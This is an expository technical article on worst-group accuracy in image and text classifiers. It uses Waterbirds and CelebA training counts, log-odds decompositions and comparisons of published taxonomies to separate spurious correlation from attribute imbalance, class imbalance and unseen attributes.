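# Separating spurious correlation from attribute and class imbalance in worst-group accuracy

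## Worst-group accuracy and the four things that can lower it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy on a test set, but the average can hide frequent errors on one kind of input. To expose such errors, researchers divide the test set into groups, compute the accuracy on each, and report the lowest, which is called worst-group accuracy.

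Much of the research on worst-group accuracy uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, oceans and lakes. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a model could classify 95% of the pictures correctly from the background alone. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land. A standard image network trained on these pictures reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

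LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give the full breakdown of the 4,795 training images:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

The original description agrees: Sagawa and colleagues name waterbirds on land as the smallest group and put it at 56. (Some later papers print the same four counts with the bird types swapped. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, do so, and so do Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*.)

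There are only 56 waterbirds on land partly because waterbirds are the rare class, at 23% of the images. If they made up half, the same 5% rule would have put about 120 of them on land. The larger reason is that land is behind only 5% of waterbirds, compared with 74% of all images. If bird and background were unrelated and the totals stayed the same, about 825 waterbirds would be on land.

Having few training examples in a group can also lower worst-group accuracy, whatever the reason there are so few. A large network can memorise 56 pictures without learning anything that carries over to new ones. The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy at test time had classified every training image correctly. In another model that Sagawa and colleagues trained, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test on the smallest group, and by 1.0 point on the largest.

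### What minimising the worst group's risk guards against

An attribute is a property of an input other than its label, here the background. A group is the set of examples with the same label and the same attribute value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The core feature is the part of the input that determines the label in both training and test data, here the bird itself.

Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, chooses the model with the lowest average loss over the training set, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right label. Write $R_g(f)$ for the expected loss (the risk) of a model $f$ on group $g$, and $\alpha_g$ for that group's share of the training data. Standard training then aims to minimise

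$$\sum_g \alpha_g R_g(f).$$

On Waterbirds the weight $\alpha_g$ is 0.73 for landbirds on land and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. That is a sensible objective if future data will have the same mix. Under subpopulation shift it will not: the groups come in new proportions $\beta_g$, while the examples within each group stay alike. A developer who does not know the new proportions can prepare for the worst of them:

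$$\min_f \; \max_{\beta} \; \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) \;=\; \min_f \; \max_g \; R_g(f).$$

The highest error over all mixtures of the groups equals the worst group's error, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term and equals that term when it has all the weight. Suppose a model errs on 1% of landbirds on land, 10% of landbirds on water, 40% of waterbirds on land and 5% of waterbirds on water. Its error is about 2.7% with the training proportions and 14% with equal groups. No mixture can push it above 40%, so reducing the error on waterbirds on land lowers this maximum. If all four groups had the same error, changing the mixture would not affect the average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives a general bound showing that the effect of changing the mixture depends on how far apart the group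 risks are.

The guarantee covers only changes in group proportions. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that it gives no protection when the examples inside a group change, which is a real danger for a group with only 56 pictures. The guarantee also concerns expected loss on new examples, but a network that has memorised its training set has almost no loss on any training group, which leaves the minimax objective almost nothing to improve.

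### Four mechanisms

The minimax objective does not depend on why a group does badly. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separate four mechanisms, which they define by comparing the probabilities of attributes and labels in training and test data.

A spurious correlation is an association between attribute and label that holds in training but not at test time. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) repeats the standard example of a classifier that learns cows from pictures of pastures and camels from pictures of deserts, then fails on cows on sand. The classifier has learned to use the background as evidence for the label, and in the unusual groups the background suggests the wrong label.

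Attribute imbalance means that some attribute value is rare in training, whether or not it goes with a label. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) finds it in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are scarce in all three classes. A classifier therefore gets little practice on sentences that contain them. (The example is not a pure one, because about three quarters of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions.)

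Class imbalance is an uneven distribution of labels, regardless of attributes. In skin cancer diagnosis, for example, benign cases far outnumber malignant ones (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*). A classifier trained on such data is biased towards predicting "benign", which lowers its accuracy on malignant cases of every kind.

An unseen attribute is an attribute value that occurs at test time but never in training. In one medical benchmark, the training images of tissue come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, where staining and sample collection may differ. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) classifies this case as "domain shift", separate from subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues' framework includes unseen attribute values as groups whose training share is zero. Either way, reweighting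 the training data cannot help a group with no examples in it.

Two simple classifiers show how different mechanisms can produce the same worst-group accuracy. A background-only classifier outputs "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. It is right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images but wrong on every waterbird on land. A constant classifier outputs "landbird" for every image. It is right on 77% of the training images and is also wrong on every waterbird on land. Both have a worst-group accuracy of zero, even though the constant classifier doesn't use the background. The background-only classifier also fails on landbirds on water, while the constant classifier fails on waterbirds on water, but worst-group accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it is only the lowest of the group accuracies.

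Real networks seem to have both faults. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on their own re-creation of Waterbirds, then tested it on the same kinds of birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the original backgrounds accounted for most of the errors in the worst group. They attributed the remaining gap between average and worst-group accuracy to class imbalance.

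### CelebA, where one group is small

The second running example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues made it into a task of deciding whether a person's hair is blond, with the person's sex as the attribute. The 162,770 training images divide as follows, again in the count by LaBonte and colleagues:

| | Female | Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
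| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

Blond men are under 1% of the data. As with waterbirds on land, their class is rare (15% of the images are of blond people) and their attribute is unusual within that class (94% of the blond people are women). If hair colour and sex were unrelated, there would be about 10,200 blond men.

But CelebA has only one small group, blond men, where Waterbirds has two, because the sexes are nearly equal in number among people who are not blond. Being male is also strong evidence for the label "not blond", since 98% of the men are not blond, while being female is poor evidence for "blond", since only 24% of the women are. A classifier that always answered "not blond" would score 85% on average and zero on blond men, without using sex at all. Yang and colleagues accordingly list both a spurious correlation and class imbalance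 for CelebA, and these two plus attribute imbalance for Waterbirds.

### Five corrections, and what a gain from them leaves open

Researchers have proposed many ways to raise worst-group accuracy. Five of them recur throughout the literature:

- Class balancing makes every label count equally, by discarding examples of the common classes, drawing the rare ones more often, or giving their losses more weight. It needs no attribute labels.
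- Group balancing does the same for groups, and so needs to know the attribute of each example it balances.
- Group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimisation") pursues the minimax objective directly: it keeps a weight for each group during training and raises the weights of the groups with the highest current loss.
- Just Train Twice, from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model in which those examples count many times over. It uses attribute labels only in a small validation set, for tuning.
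- Last-layer retraining keeps the features of a trained network and refits only the final linear layer on held-out data. The version by Kirichenko and colleagues, deep feature reweighting or DFR, balances the groups in that data.

A rise in worst-group accuracy after one of these corrections rarely shows which of the four mechanisms was corrected, because a single method can change several at once. On Waterbirds, group balancing by discarding examples leaves 56 images in each group, 224 in all. This changes three mechanisms, since it equalizes the classes, equalizes the backgrounds, and removes the association between them. Class balancing by discarding examples is more selective. It cuts the landbirds to 1,113 and leaves the 95% association unchanged, but it also shrinks a small group, landbirds on water, from 184 images to about 56. On CelebA, class balancing keeps all 1,387 blond men and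 triples their share of the data.

Many papers nonetheless treat worst-group accuracy as a measure of one mechanism. Idrissi and colleagues justify pursuing it by saying that it reduces reliance on spurious correlations. That inference can be sound when the data rule out other causes. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy as a simple indicator of reliance on a spurious feature, and its skewed version of CelebA has groups of 25, 4,975, 4,975 and 25 images. Each class and each sex therefore has 5,000 images, so only the association between class and sex, and the tiny groups it creates, can lower the score. The usual Waterbirds and CelebA training sets are not balanced in this way.

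The score also varies for reasons other than the four mechanisms. Standard training on Waterbirds gives a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, 74.9% in the main comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, and 85.5% in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, who chose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The same method can therefore appear to be a large improvement or none at all, depending on which baseline it is compared with.

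Worst-group accuracy also depends on which examples are chosen within each group. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on selecting small training subsets, compared subsets of Waterbirds of equal size. An ordinary random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. A random subset with a larger share of birds on unusual backgrounds, which weakens the correlation, gave 63.7%. Choosing difficult examples while keeping the same group proportions, and therefore the same correlation, lowered accuracy to 52.2%.

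## How the four mechanisms are defined and told apart mathematically

Worst-group accuracy does not identify why a group does badly, but the effect of each kind of imbalance on a prediction can be calculated from the training counts. Yang and colleagues split the probability of a label given an input into three factors, one each for the core feature, the attribute and the class. They define the four mechanisms as conditions on the attribute and class factors.

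### Splitting a prediction into three factors

Write $y$ for the label, $c$ for the core feature and $a$ for the attribute, and treat the input $x$ as the pair $(c, a)$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(c, a \mid y)}{P(c, a)} \, P(y).$$

The numerator equals $P(c \mid y)\,P(a \mid y, c)$ and the denominator equals $P(c)\,P(a \mid c)$. Regrouping them gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(c \mid y)}{P(c)}}_{\text{core feature}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, c)}{P(a \mid c)}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}.$$

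The core term is the ratio of how common the core feature is within class $y$ to how common it is overall. Yang and colleagues treat this term as the same in training and test data and set it aside. The attribute term is above 1 when the attribute is evidence for the label, below 1 when it is evidence against it, and 1 when it adds no information about the label beyond the core feature. With several attributes, the attribute term becomes a product of one such ratio per attribute if the attributes are independent of each other both overall and within each class.

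The background can matter only when the core feature $c$ leaves some doubt about the label. If $c$ fully determined the label, knowing the label would add nothing to knowing $c$, so $P(a \mid y, c)$ would equal $P(a \mid c)$ for the correct label and the attribute term would always be 1. Therefore $c$ has to stand for imperfect evidence about the bird, such as a small or half-hidden outline, rather than its true species.

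Here are the four conditions, where $a'$ is another value of the attribute and $y'$ another label:

| Mechanism | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $P(a \mid y, c) \gg P(a \mid c)$ | $P(a \mid y, c) = P(a \mid c)$ |
| Attribute imbalance | $P(a \mid y, c) \gg P(a' \mid y, c)$ | $P(a \mid y, c) = P(a' \mid y, c)$ |
| Class imbalance | $P(y) \gg P(y')$ | $P(y) = P(y')$ |
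| Unseen attribute | $P(a \mid y, c) = 0$ | $P(a \mid y, c) > 0$ |

A spurious correlation raises the attribute term for the label that usually goes with the attribute. Class imbalance raises the class term for the common label. For an attribute value that never occurs in training, the attribute term is zero divided by zero. The training data simply don't determine what the prediction should be, and the outcome depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. (If a value is missing from one class but present in another, the term for the missing class is a true zero. That is the most extreme spurious correlation possible, although Yang and colleagues count any test group without training examples under the unseen heading.)

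The real test sets do not fully meet the test conditions in these definitions. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training with group-aware priors, gives the test counts. Waterbirds has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so background and bird are unrelated, but landbirds still make up 78% of the images. CelebA departs further from the conditions because hair colour and sex are still associated in its test set. It contains 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men, so men make up 7% of the blond people but 44% of the others. The definitions still fit because worst-group accuracy ignores group size, which amounts to testing on a balanced set.

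### Waterbirds and CelebA in log-odds

The attribute term as written depends partly on the class proportions. In the Waterbirds training set, water is behind 95% of waterbirds and 26% of all images, a ratio of 3.7. Land is behind 95% of landbirds and 74% of all images, a ratio of 1.3. The ratios differ despite the same 95% match rate because the denominator averages over the classes, and landbirds dominate that average.

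Comparing two labels directly removes the problem. Dividing $P(y \mid x)$ by $P(y' \mid x)$ cancels both denominators, and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y' \mid x)} = \ln \frac{P(c \mid y)}{P(c \mid y')} + \ln \frac{P(a \mid y, c)}{P(a \mid y', c)} + \ln \frac{P(y)}{P(y')}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of label $y$ against label $y'$. It is zero when the two are equally likely and negative when $y'$ is more likely. If we also assume that the attribute and the core feature are independent within each class, so that $P(a \mid y, c) = P(a \mid y)$, we can compute the attribute part from group counts alone. This assumption should roughly hold in Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues assigned backgrounds at a fixed rate per class. It is more doubtful in CelebA, because blond hair may look different on men and women, for instance in length.

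The figures that follow are fresh arithmetic on the training counts, not published results. For a waterbird on land, the background contributes

$$\ln \frac{56/1{,}113}{3{,}498/3{,}682} \approx -2.94$$

to the log-odds of the right label, and the class prior contributes $\ln(1{,}113/3{,}682) \approx -1.20$. For a blond man the corresponding figures are

$$\ln \frac{1{,}387/24{,}267}{66{,}874/138{,}503} \approx -2.13 \quad \text{and} \quad \ln \frac{24{,}267}{138{,}503} \approx -1.74.$$

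The class prior thus supplies about 29% of the tilt against waterbirds on land and about 45% of the tilt against blond men. The same calculation for two more groups shows how differently the datasets are built (the totals come from unrounded figures):

| Group | From the attribute | From the class prior | Total | Odds against the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | −2.94 | −1.20 | −4.13 | 62 to 1 |
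| Landbird on water | −2.94 | +1.20 | −1.75 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Blond man | −2.13 | −1.74 | −3.88 | 48 to 1 |
| Blond woman | +0.60 | −1.74 | −1.14 | 3.1 to 1 |

The last column is the ratio of two training counts, such as 3,498 landbirds on land to 56 waterbirds on land. It also measures how strong the evidence from the core feature must be for a classifier to predict the rarer class. A classifier that reproduced the training probabilities would call a bird on land a waterbird only if its appearance were at least 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird.

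In Waterbirds, the background is equally strong evidence for the wrong label in both unusual groups, but the class prior makes waterbirds on land much harder to classify than landbirds on water. In CelebA, being female is weak evidence for blond hair and the class prior outweighs it, so the odds are against the right label even for blond women. Removing only the class prior would lower the odds against the right label from 62:1 to about 19:1 for waterbirds on land, and from 48:1 to about 8:1 for blond men.

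These numbers measure a skew in the data, which a trained network may not reproduce. Accounting for 29% of the log-odds also doesn't mean accounting for 29% of the errors.

### Rare attributes do not tilt the odds

Attribute imbalance does not fit this scheme. Suppose 1% of waterbirds and 1% of landbirds were photographed at night, so that night is rare but independent of the label. The attribute term is 0.01/0.01 = 1 for night and 0.99/0.99 = 1 for day, and both would still equal 1 if night were ten times rarer. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the attribute term is 1 when the attribute is independent of the label.

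Yet their summary of the four mechanisms goes from the training condition for attribute imbalance, $P(a \mid y, c) \gg P(a' \mid y, c)$, to a lower probability of label $y$ for inputs with the rare value $a'$:

$$\frac{P(a \mid y, c)}{P(a \mid c)} \gg \frac{P(a' \mid y, c)}{P(a' \mid c)} \;\Rightarrow\; P(y \mid c, a) \gg P(y \mid c, a').$$

The first inequality here does not follow from the training condition, as the night example shows. Rearranged, it requires that

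$$\frac{P(a \mid y, c)}{P(a' \mid y, c)} \gg \frac{P(a \mid c)}{P(a' \mid c)},$$

meaning that the common value must dominate class $y$ more heavily than it dominates the data as a whole. That is an association between attribute and label, which is what the scheme elsewhere calls a spurious correlation. Nor can the conclusion hold for every label at once. The probabilities of all labels add up to 1 for any given input, so if the rare value lowers the probability of one label, it must raise that of another.

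Attribute imbalance has been hard to apply as a category, perhaps for this reason. Yang and colleagues list it as the only mechanism in MultiNLI, although they describe negation in that dataset as highly correlated with contradiction. They do not list it for CelebA, but *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) introduces CelebA as a dataset for exploring attribute imbalance.

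A model of Pan and colleagues makes the same point about accuracy. They describe a training set with two labels and two attribute values by three numbers: the share $\beta$ of the positive class, and the rates $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ at which the attribute agrees with the label in the positive and the negative class. Each input has a core part and an attribute part, both with normally distributed noise, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how cleanly each part reveals its value. A linear classifier puts some weight $\tau$ on the attribute part relative to the core part, and has an offset $b$ that leans towards one label whatever the input. Its accuracy on a group is

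$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau\,m_2 + y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the class, and $s$ is $+1$ when the attribute agrees with the label and $-1$ when it does not. (The published formula omits the sign of the label from the first two terms; this version restores it.)

Now let the classes be equal and let 99% of each class have the same attribute value. The attribute part contains no information about the label, so the best linear classifier for that training set has $\tau = 0$ and $b = 0$, the same as for a perfectly balanced set. With $m_1 = m_2 = 2$, its accuracy is 92.1% in every group, including the rare ones. Pan and colleagues also found in a wider search that imbalance need not be harmful. They averaged the four group accuracies for each of $49^3$ combinations of $\beta$, $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$.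 The best tenth all scored at least 91.8%, within 0.3 points of the balanced set.

But this model assumes that the classifier knows the training probabilities exactly. A real network has to estimate them from examples, so a rare attribute must do its harm by leaving too few examples to learn from. Sagawa and colleagues account for this in a version of group DRO that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. The term is a rough estimate of how much worse the group will do on new data than on its training data. It is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for a group of 3,498.

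Their experiments with regularisation (methods that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly) suggest how to tell a shortage of examples from a tilt in the odds. The Waterbirds network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy had an ordinary penalty on large weights, and it made errors only on new images. With a penalty 10,000 times stronger, the network could no longer fit all its training data. Its worst-group accuracy was then 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, so most of the errors were already present in training, where minimising the average loss favours the common groups. The separation is incomplete, because a network can reach perfect training accuracy by using the background for most images and memorising the exceptions.

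### Two other ways to divide the same shifts

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal et al., 2021) defines rare attributes in a way that avoids the difficulty. It treats the label as one attribute among several. Training and test data differ only in how often each combination of attributes occurs, and all combinations are equally common in the test data. The running example is a set of simple drawings in which the task is to recognise a shape whatever its colour.

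A spurious correlation exists when colour and shape are associated in training but not in testing. "Low-data drift" means that some value is much rarer in training than in testing:

$$P_{\text{train}}(a = v) \ll P_{\text{test}}(a = v).$$

A training set with a handful of red shapes and thousands of blue ones would meet this condition. The condition compares training with test data and does not involve the label, so it covers an attribute value that is equally rare in every class. "Unseen data shift" is the limiting case in which the value's training probability is zero. For this case, Wiles and colleagues also require at least two other values of the attribute to occur in training, because a model trained only on blue shapes cannot learn that colour is irrelevant.

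They justify the division by writing the share of a label as

$$P(y) = \sum_a P(y \mid a)\,P(a).$$

Spurious correlation concerns $P(y \mid a)$, while low-data drift and unseen data shift concern $P(a)$. Together, these two factors determine the joint distribution of attribute and label, so combinations of the shifts can describe any change in it. The definitions don't include a separate term for class imbalance. If 77% of birds are landbirds on every background, the skew is in $P(y \mid a)$, even though bird type and background are independent. One could also call this low-data drift in the label, since the label counts as an attribute.

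Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use only two categories and give a formula for the size of each. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label. Values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions form a set $\mathcal{S}$, and values that occur in both form a set $\mathcal{T}$. Diversity shift and correlation shift are then

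$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. If the hospital is the only such feature, and every test image comes from a hospital absent from training, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. In Waterbirds, with the background as the feature, the published counts give a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of about 0.35.

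A rare attribute value that is independent of the label adds nothing to diversity shift, because it occurs in both distributions, and nothing to correlation shift, because each label is as likely with it as without it. Ye and colleagues also assume that the classes have the same proportions in training and testing, and suggest reweighting the data where they don't, which removes class imbalance before either shift is measured.

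The schemes line up as follows:

| Situation in training | Yang and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute associated with the label | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Correlation shift |
| Attribute value rare in every class | Attribute imbalance | Low-data drift | Zero on both measures |
| One class rare | Class imbalance | No separate name | Assumed away |
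| Attribute value absent | Attribute generalization | Unseen data shift | Diversity shift |

Wiles and colleagues also treat the boundary between rare and absent differently from Ye and colleagues. Suppose a fifth of the test images are red. In Wiles and colleagues' scheme, going from ten red training images to none is a small step along one scale. In Ye and colleagues' formulas, red adds 0.1 to diversity shift if it is absent from training, and nothing if even one training image is red. Ye and colleagues' estimation method softens this jump by treating very low probabilities as zero. The gradual view seems more realistic for a network, which learns little more from one red image than from none.

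### How one mechanism brings on another

The mechanisms are separate conditions, but a dataset's proportions are not free to vary separately. With two labels and two attribute values, Pan and colleagues' three numbers fix everything else, including how common the attribute is. In Waterbirds $\beta$ is 0.23 and both agreement rates are 0.95, so the share of water backgrounds must be

$$0.23 \times 0.95 + 0.77 \times 0.05 \approx 0.26.$$

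Water backgrounds are scarce in Waterbirds only because waterbirds are scarce and usually appear on water. If the two classes were the same size and 95% of each still appeared on its usual background, the share of images with water backgrounds would be 0.50. The attribute imbalance that Yang and colleagues list for this dataset therefore results from the other two mechanisms they list, class imbalance and spurious correlation.

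Effects on accuracy are not additive either. In Pan and colleagues' formula with $m_1 = m_2 = 2$, a classifier with neither fault gets 92% in every group. If it puts half as much weight on the attribute as on the core feature ($\tau = 0.5$), its accuracy falls to 74% in the two groups with a misleading attribute. If it ignores the attribute but is biased towards the negative class ($b = -1.1$), its accuracy is also 74% in both groups of the positive class. With both faults, its accuracy in the positive group with a misleading attribute is 47%. Each fault alone lowers that group's accuracy by 18 points, and both together lower it by 45, so no fixed share of the worst group's errors can be attributed to either fault.

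Scarcity can also make a model use a shortcut in the first place. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, models use sex as a shortcut in CelebA because there are very few blond men, so they learn to treat being male as evidence that someone is not blond. Hackstein and Bender (2025) make the argument precise in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*. If a coin toss decides whether each example has a feature, whatever its class, the probability that the feature takes the same value in all $n$ examples of the rare class is $2^{1-n}$. With ten examples this is 1 in 512, so among 1,000 such features about two would match the rare class perfectly. Examples of the common class can reveal the coincidence, because about half of them will have the same value.

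They then ran a simulation with Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals. One hospital supplied 90% of the 100 rare-class images but only 10% of the common-class images. The common class had $k$ times as many images, and training drew equally from both classes. The average accuracy over the four groups was lowest at $k = 1$, when the classes were the same size and the classifier partly relied on the hospital's colour saturation. This average rose for moderate $k$ and fell again at $k = 30$.

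The factorisation predicts none of this variation. The hospital shifts the odds towards one class by the same 9 to 1 at every $k$, and equal sampling cancels the class prior, so the odds stay the same. The number of training images does change, and is only 200 at $k = 1$. The simulation is therefore good evidence that scarce data increases reliance on a shortcut, but it provides no evidence that unequal classes do, at least while the ratio is moderate. It does not test the coin-toss argument, because the experimenters built in the association and a perfect match by chance across 100 images is practically impossible.

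Results on other data also indicate that the number of rare examples matters more than the ratio. For smile recognition in CelebA portraits, standard training with 100 rare-class and 3,000 common-class images reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 74.9%. With 200 rare-class and 2,000 common-class images, fewer in total, it reached 84.5%.

A theorem covers the opposite case, where the classes stay balanced and only the correlation grows. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, a share $\rho$ of the training data comes from a subpopulation in which the attribute always agrees with the label, and the rest comes from one in which it always disagrees. Both classes are equally common in each, so the correlation between attribute and label is $2\rho - 1$. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the risks on the agreeing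 and disagreeing subpopulations, and let $f_\rho$ minimise the average risk $\rho R_1 + (1-\rho) R_2$. Write $G(\rho)$ for the amount by which $R_2$ exceeds $R_1$ under that model. Then for any $\rho_1 < \rho_2$, starting from one half,

$$G(\rho_1) \le G(\rho_2).$$

The proof compares $f_{\rho_1}$ and $f_{\rho_2}$ at $\rho_1$ and at $\rho_2$. Each model is the best one at its own $\rho$, so it does at least as well there as the other. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives the result. Therefore, if the two risks are equal at $\rho = 1/2$, the gap between them never shrinks as the correlation strengthens.

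It may stay at zero, though, because an available model that classifies perfectly from the core feature alone is optimal at every $\rho$. The proof also doesn't depend on one subpopulation having a misleading attribute. The same inequality would hold for any two kinds of data, such as sharp and blurred photographs, whenever one gains weight at the expense of the other. So the theorem shows that a group's relative risk cannot improve as its share falls, but not that the use of a spurious feature is the reason.

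The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in small trained networks. The task was to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. In a chosen share of the training examples, the largest integer alone gave the right answer, and the test used only examples in which it gave the wrong one. At a share of 50%, where this shortcut is useless, none of 30 networks with two layers and two attention heads per layer reached perfect test accuracy. At 70%, 13 did, and at 90%, 23 did. Among networks with one layer and one head, the number fell from 10 of 30 to none as the share rose.

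Chou and Hoang propose that a network quickly learns the examples that fit the shortcut, which then barely affect training. The exceptions then dominate, and a network with enough capacity reorganises around the true rule. Their measurements fit this account, since at 90% the exceptions exerted roughly 9 to 17 times as much pull on the network's weights, but they did not test it by intervening on the process. The success rates are also generous, because a network counted as successful if it reached perfect accuracy at any check during training. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 networks succeeded at some point, but 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

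## Measuring which mechanisms a dataset contains

The definitions of the four mechanisms say that one probability is much larger than another, but not how much larger. To turn them into measurements, Yang and colleagues compute three quantities from a dataset's group counts and check whether any group is missing from training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an attribute and count the examples with each combination of label and attribute value, separately for the training and test sets.
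2. Measure how evenly the labels are spread. The entropy of a label $Y$ with $k$ possible values is $H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\ln P(y)$, which reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when all labels are equally common. Dividing by $\ln k$ gives the normalised entropy, which is 1 for equal classes and near 0 when one class covers almost everything. Do the same for the attribute $A$.
3. Measure how much the attribute reveals about the label. This is their mutual information, $I(A;Y) = \sum_{a,y} P(a,y)\ln\frac{P(a,y)}{P(a)P(y)}$, which is zero when the two are unrelated.
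4. Look for groups that have test examples but no training examples.

Mutual information can't exceed either of the two entropies, so Yang and colleagues divide it by their average:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}.$$

The normalised mutual information is 0 when attribute and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For Waterbirds, the training counts give $H(Y) = 0.542$, $H(A) = 0.572$ and $I(A;Y) = 0.373$, so it is $0.746/1.114 = 0.67$. For CelebA, the same quantities are 0.421, 0.680 and 0.058, which give $0.116/1.101 = 0.11$.

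| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy of the labels | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Normalised entropy of the attribute | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Test groups absent from training | None | None |

This is fresh arithmetic on the counts, and it agrees with the published values. (Yang and colleagues print mutual information in natural logarithms but entropies in base 2. Anyone who combines those columns directly will get 0.46 for Waterbirds instead of 0.67.)

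Normalised entropy falls slowly at first as a distribution becomes uneven. It is 0.97 for a 60:40 split and 0.47 for a 90:10 split. CelebA's label entropy of 0.61 therefore reflects a severe imbalance of 85:15, while its attribute entropy of 0.98 reflects a mild one of 58:42.

The mechanisms are differences between training and test data, so the test set has to be measured too. In the Waterbirds test set, the mutual information is exactly zero. In the CelebA test set, the counts in *Mind the GAP* give a normalised value of 0.08, not far below the 0.11 in training. So average accuracy on the CelebA test set would hardly penalise a model for using sex to predict hair colour, while worst-group accuracy would.

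### How Yang and colleagues classify 12 datasets

Yang and colleagues applied these measures to 12 datasets. In the table, the three numerical columns are normalised, and "unseen" stands for an unseen attribute:

| Dataset | Task (and attribute) | Mutual information | Attribute entropy | Class entropy | Mechanisms listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Spurious, attribute, class |
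| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia in chest X-rays (hospital) | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | Spurious, attribute, class |
| CelebA | Blond hair (sex) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Spurious, class |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog (indoors or outdoors) | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Spurious |
| MultiNLI | Relation of two sentences (negation) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Attribute |
| MIMIC-CXR | Healthy chest X-ray (race and sex) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | Attribute |
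| CheXpert | Healthy chest X-ray (race and sex) | <0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | Attribute, class |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment (identity mentioned) | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | Attribute, class |
| MIMICNotes | Death in hospital, from notes (sex) | <0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.45 | Class |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object (setting) | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Attribute, class, unseen |
| ImageNetBG | 9 kinds of object | – | – | 1.00 | Unseen |
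| Living17 | 17 kinds of animal (subtype, unlabelled) | – | – | 1.00 | Unseen |

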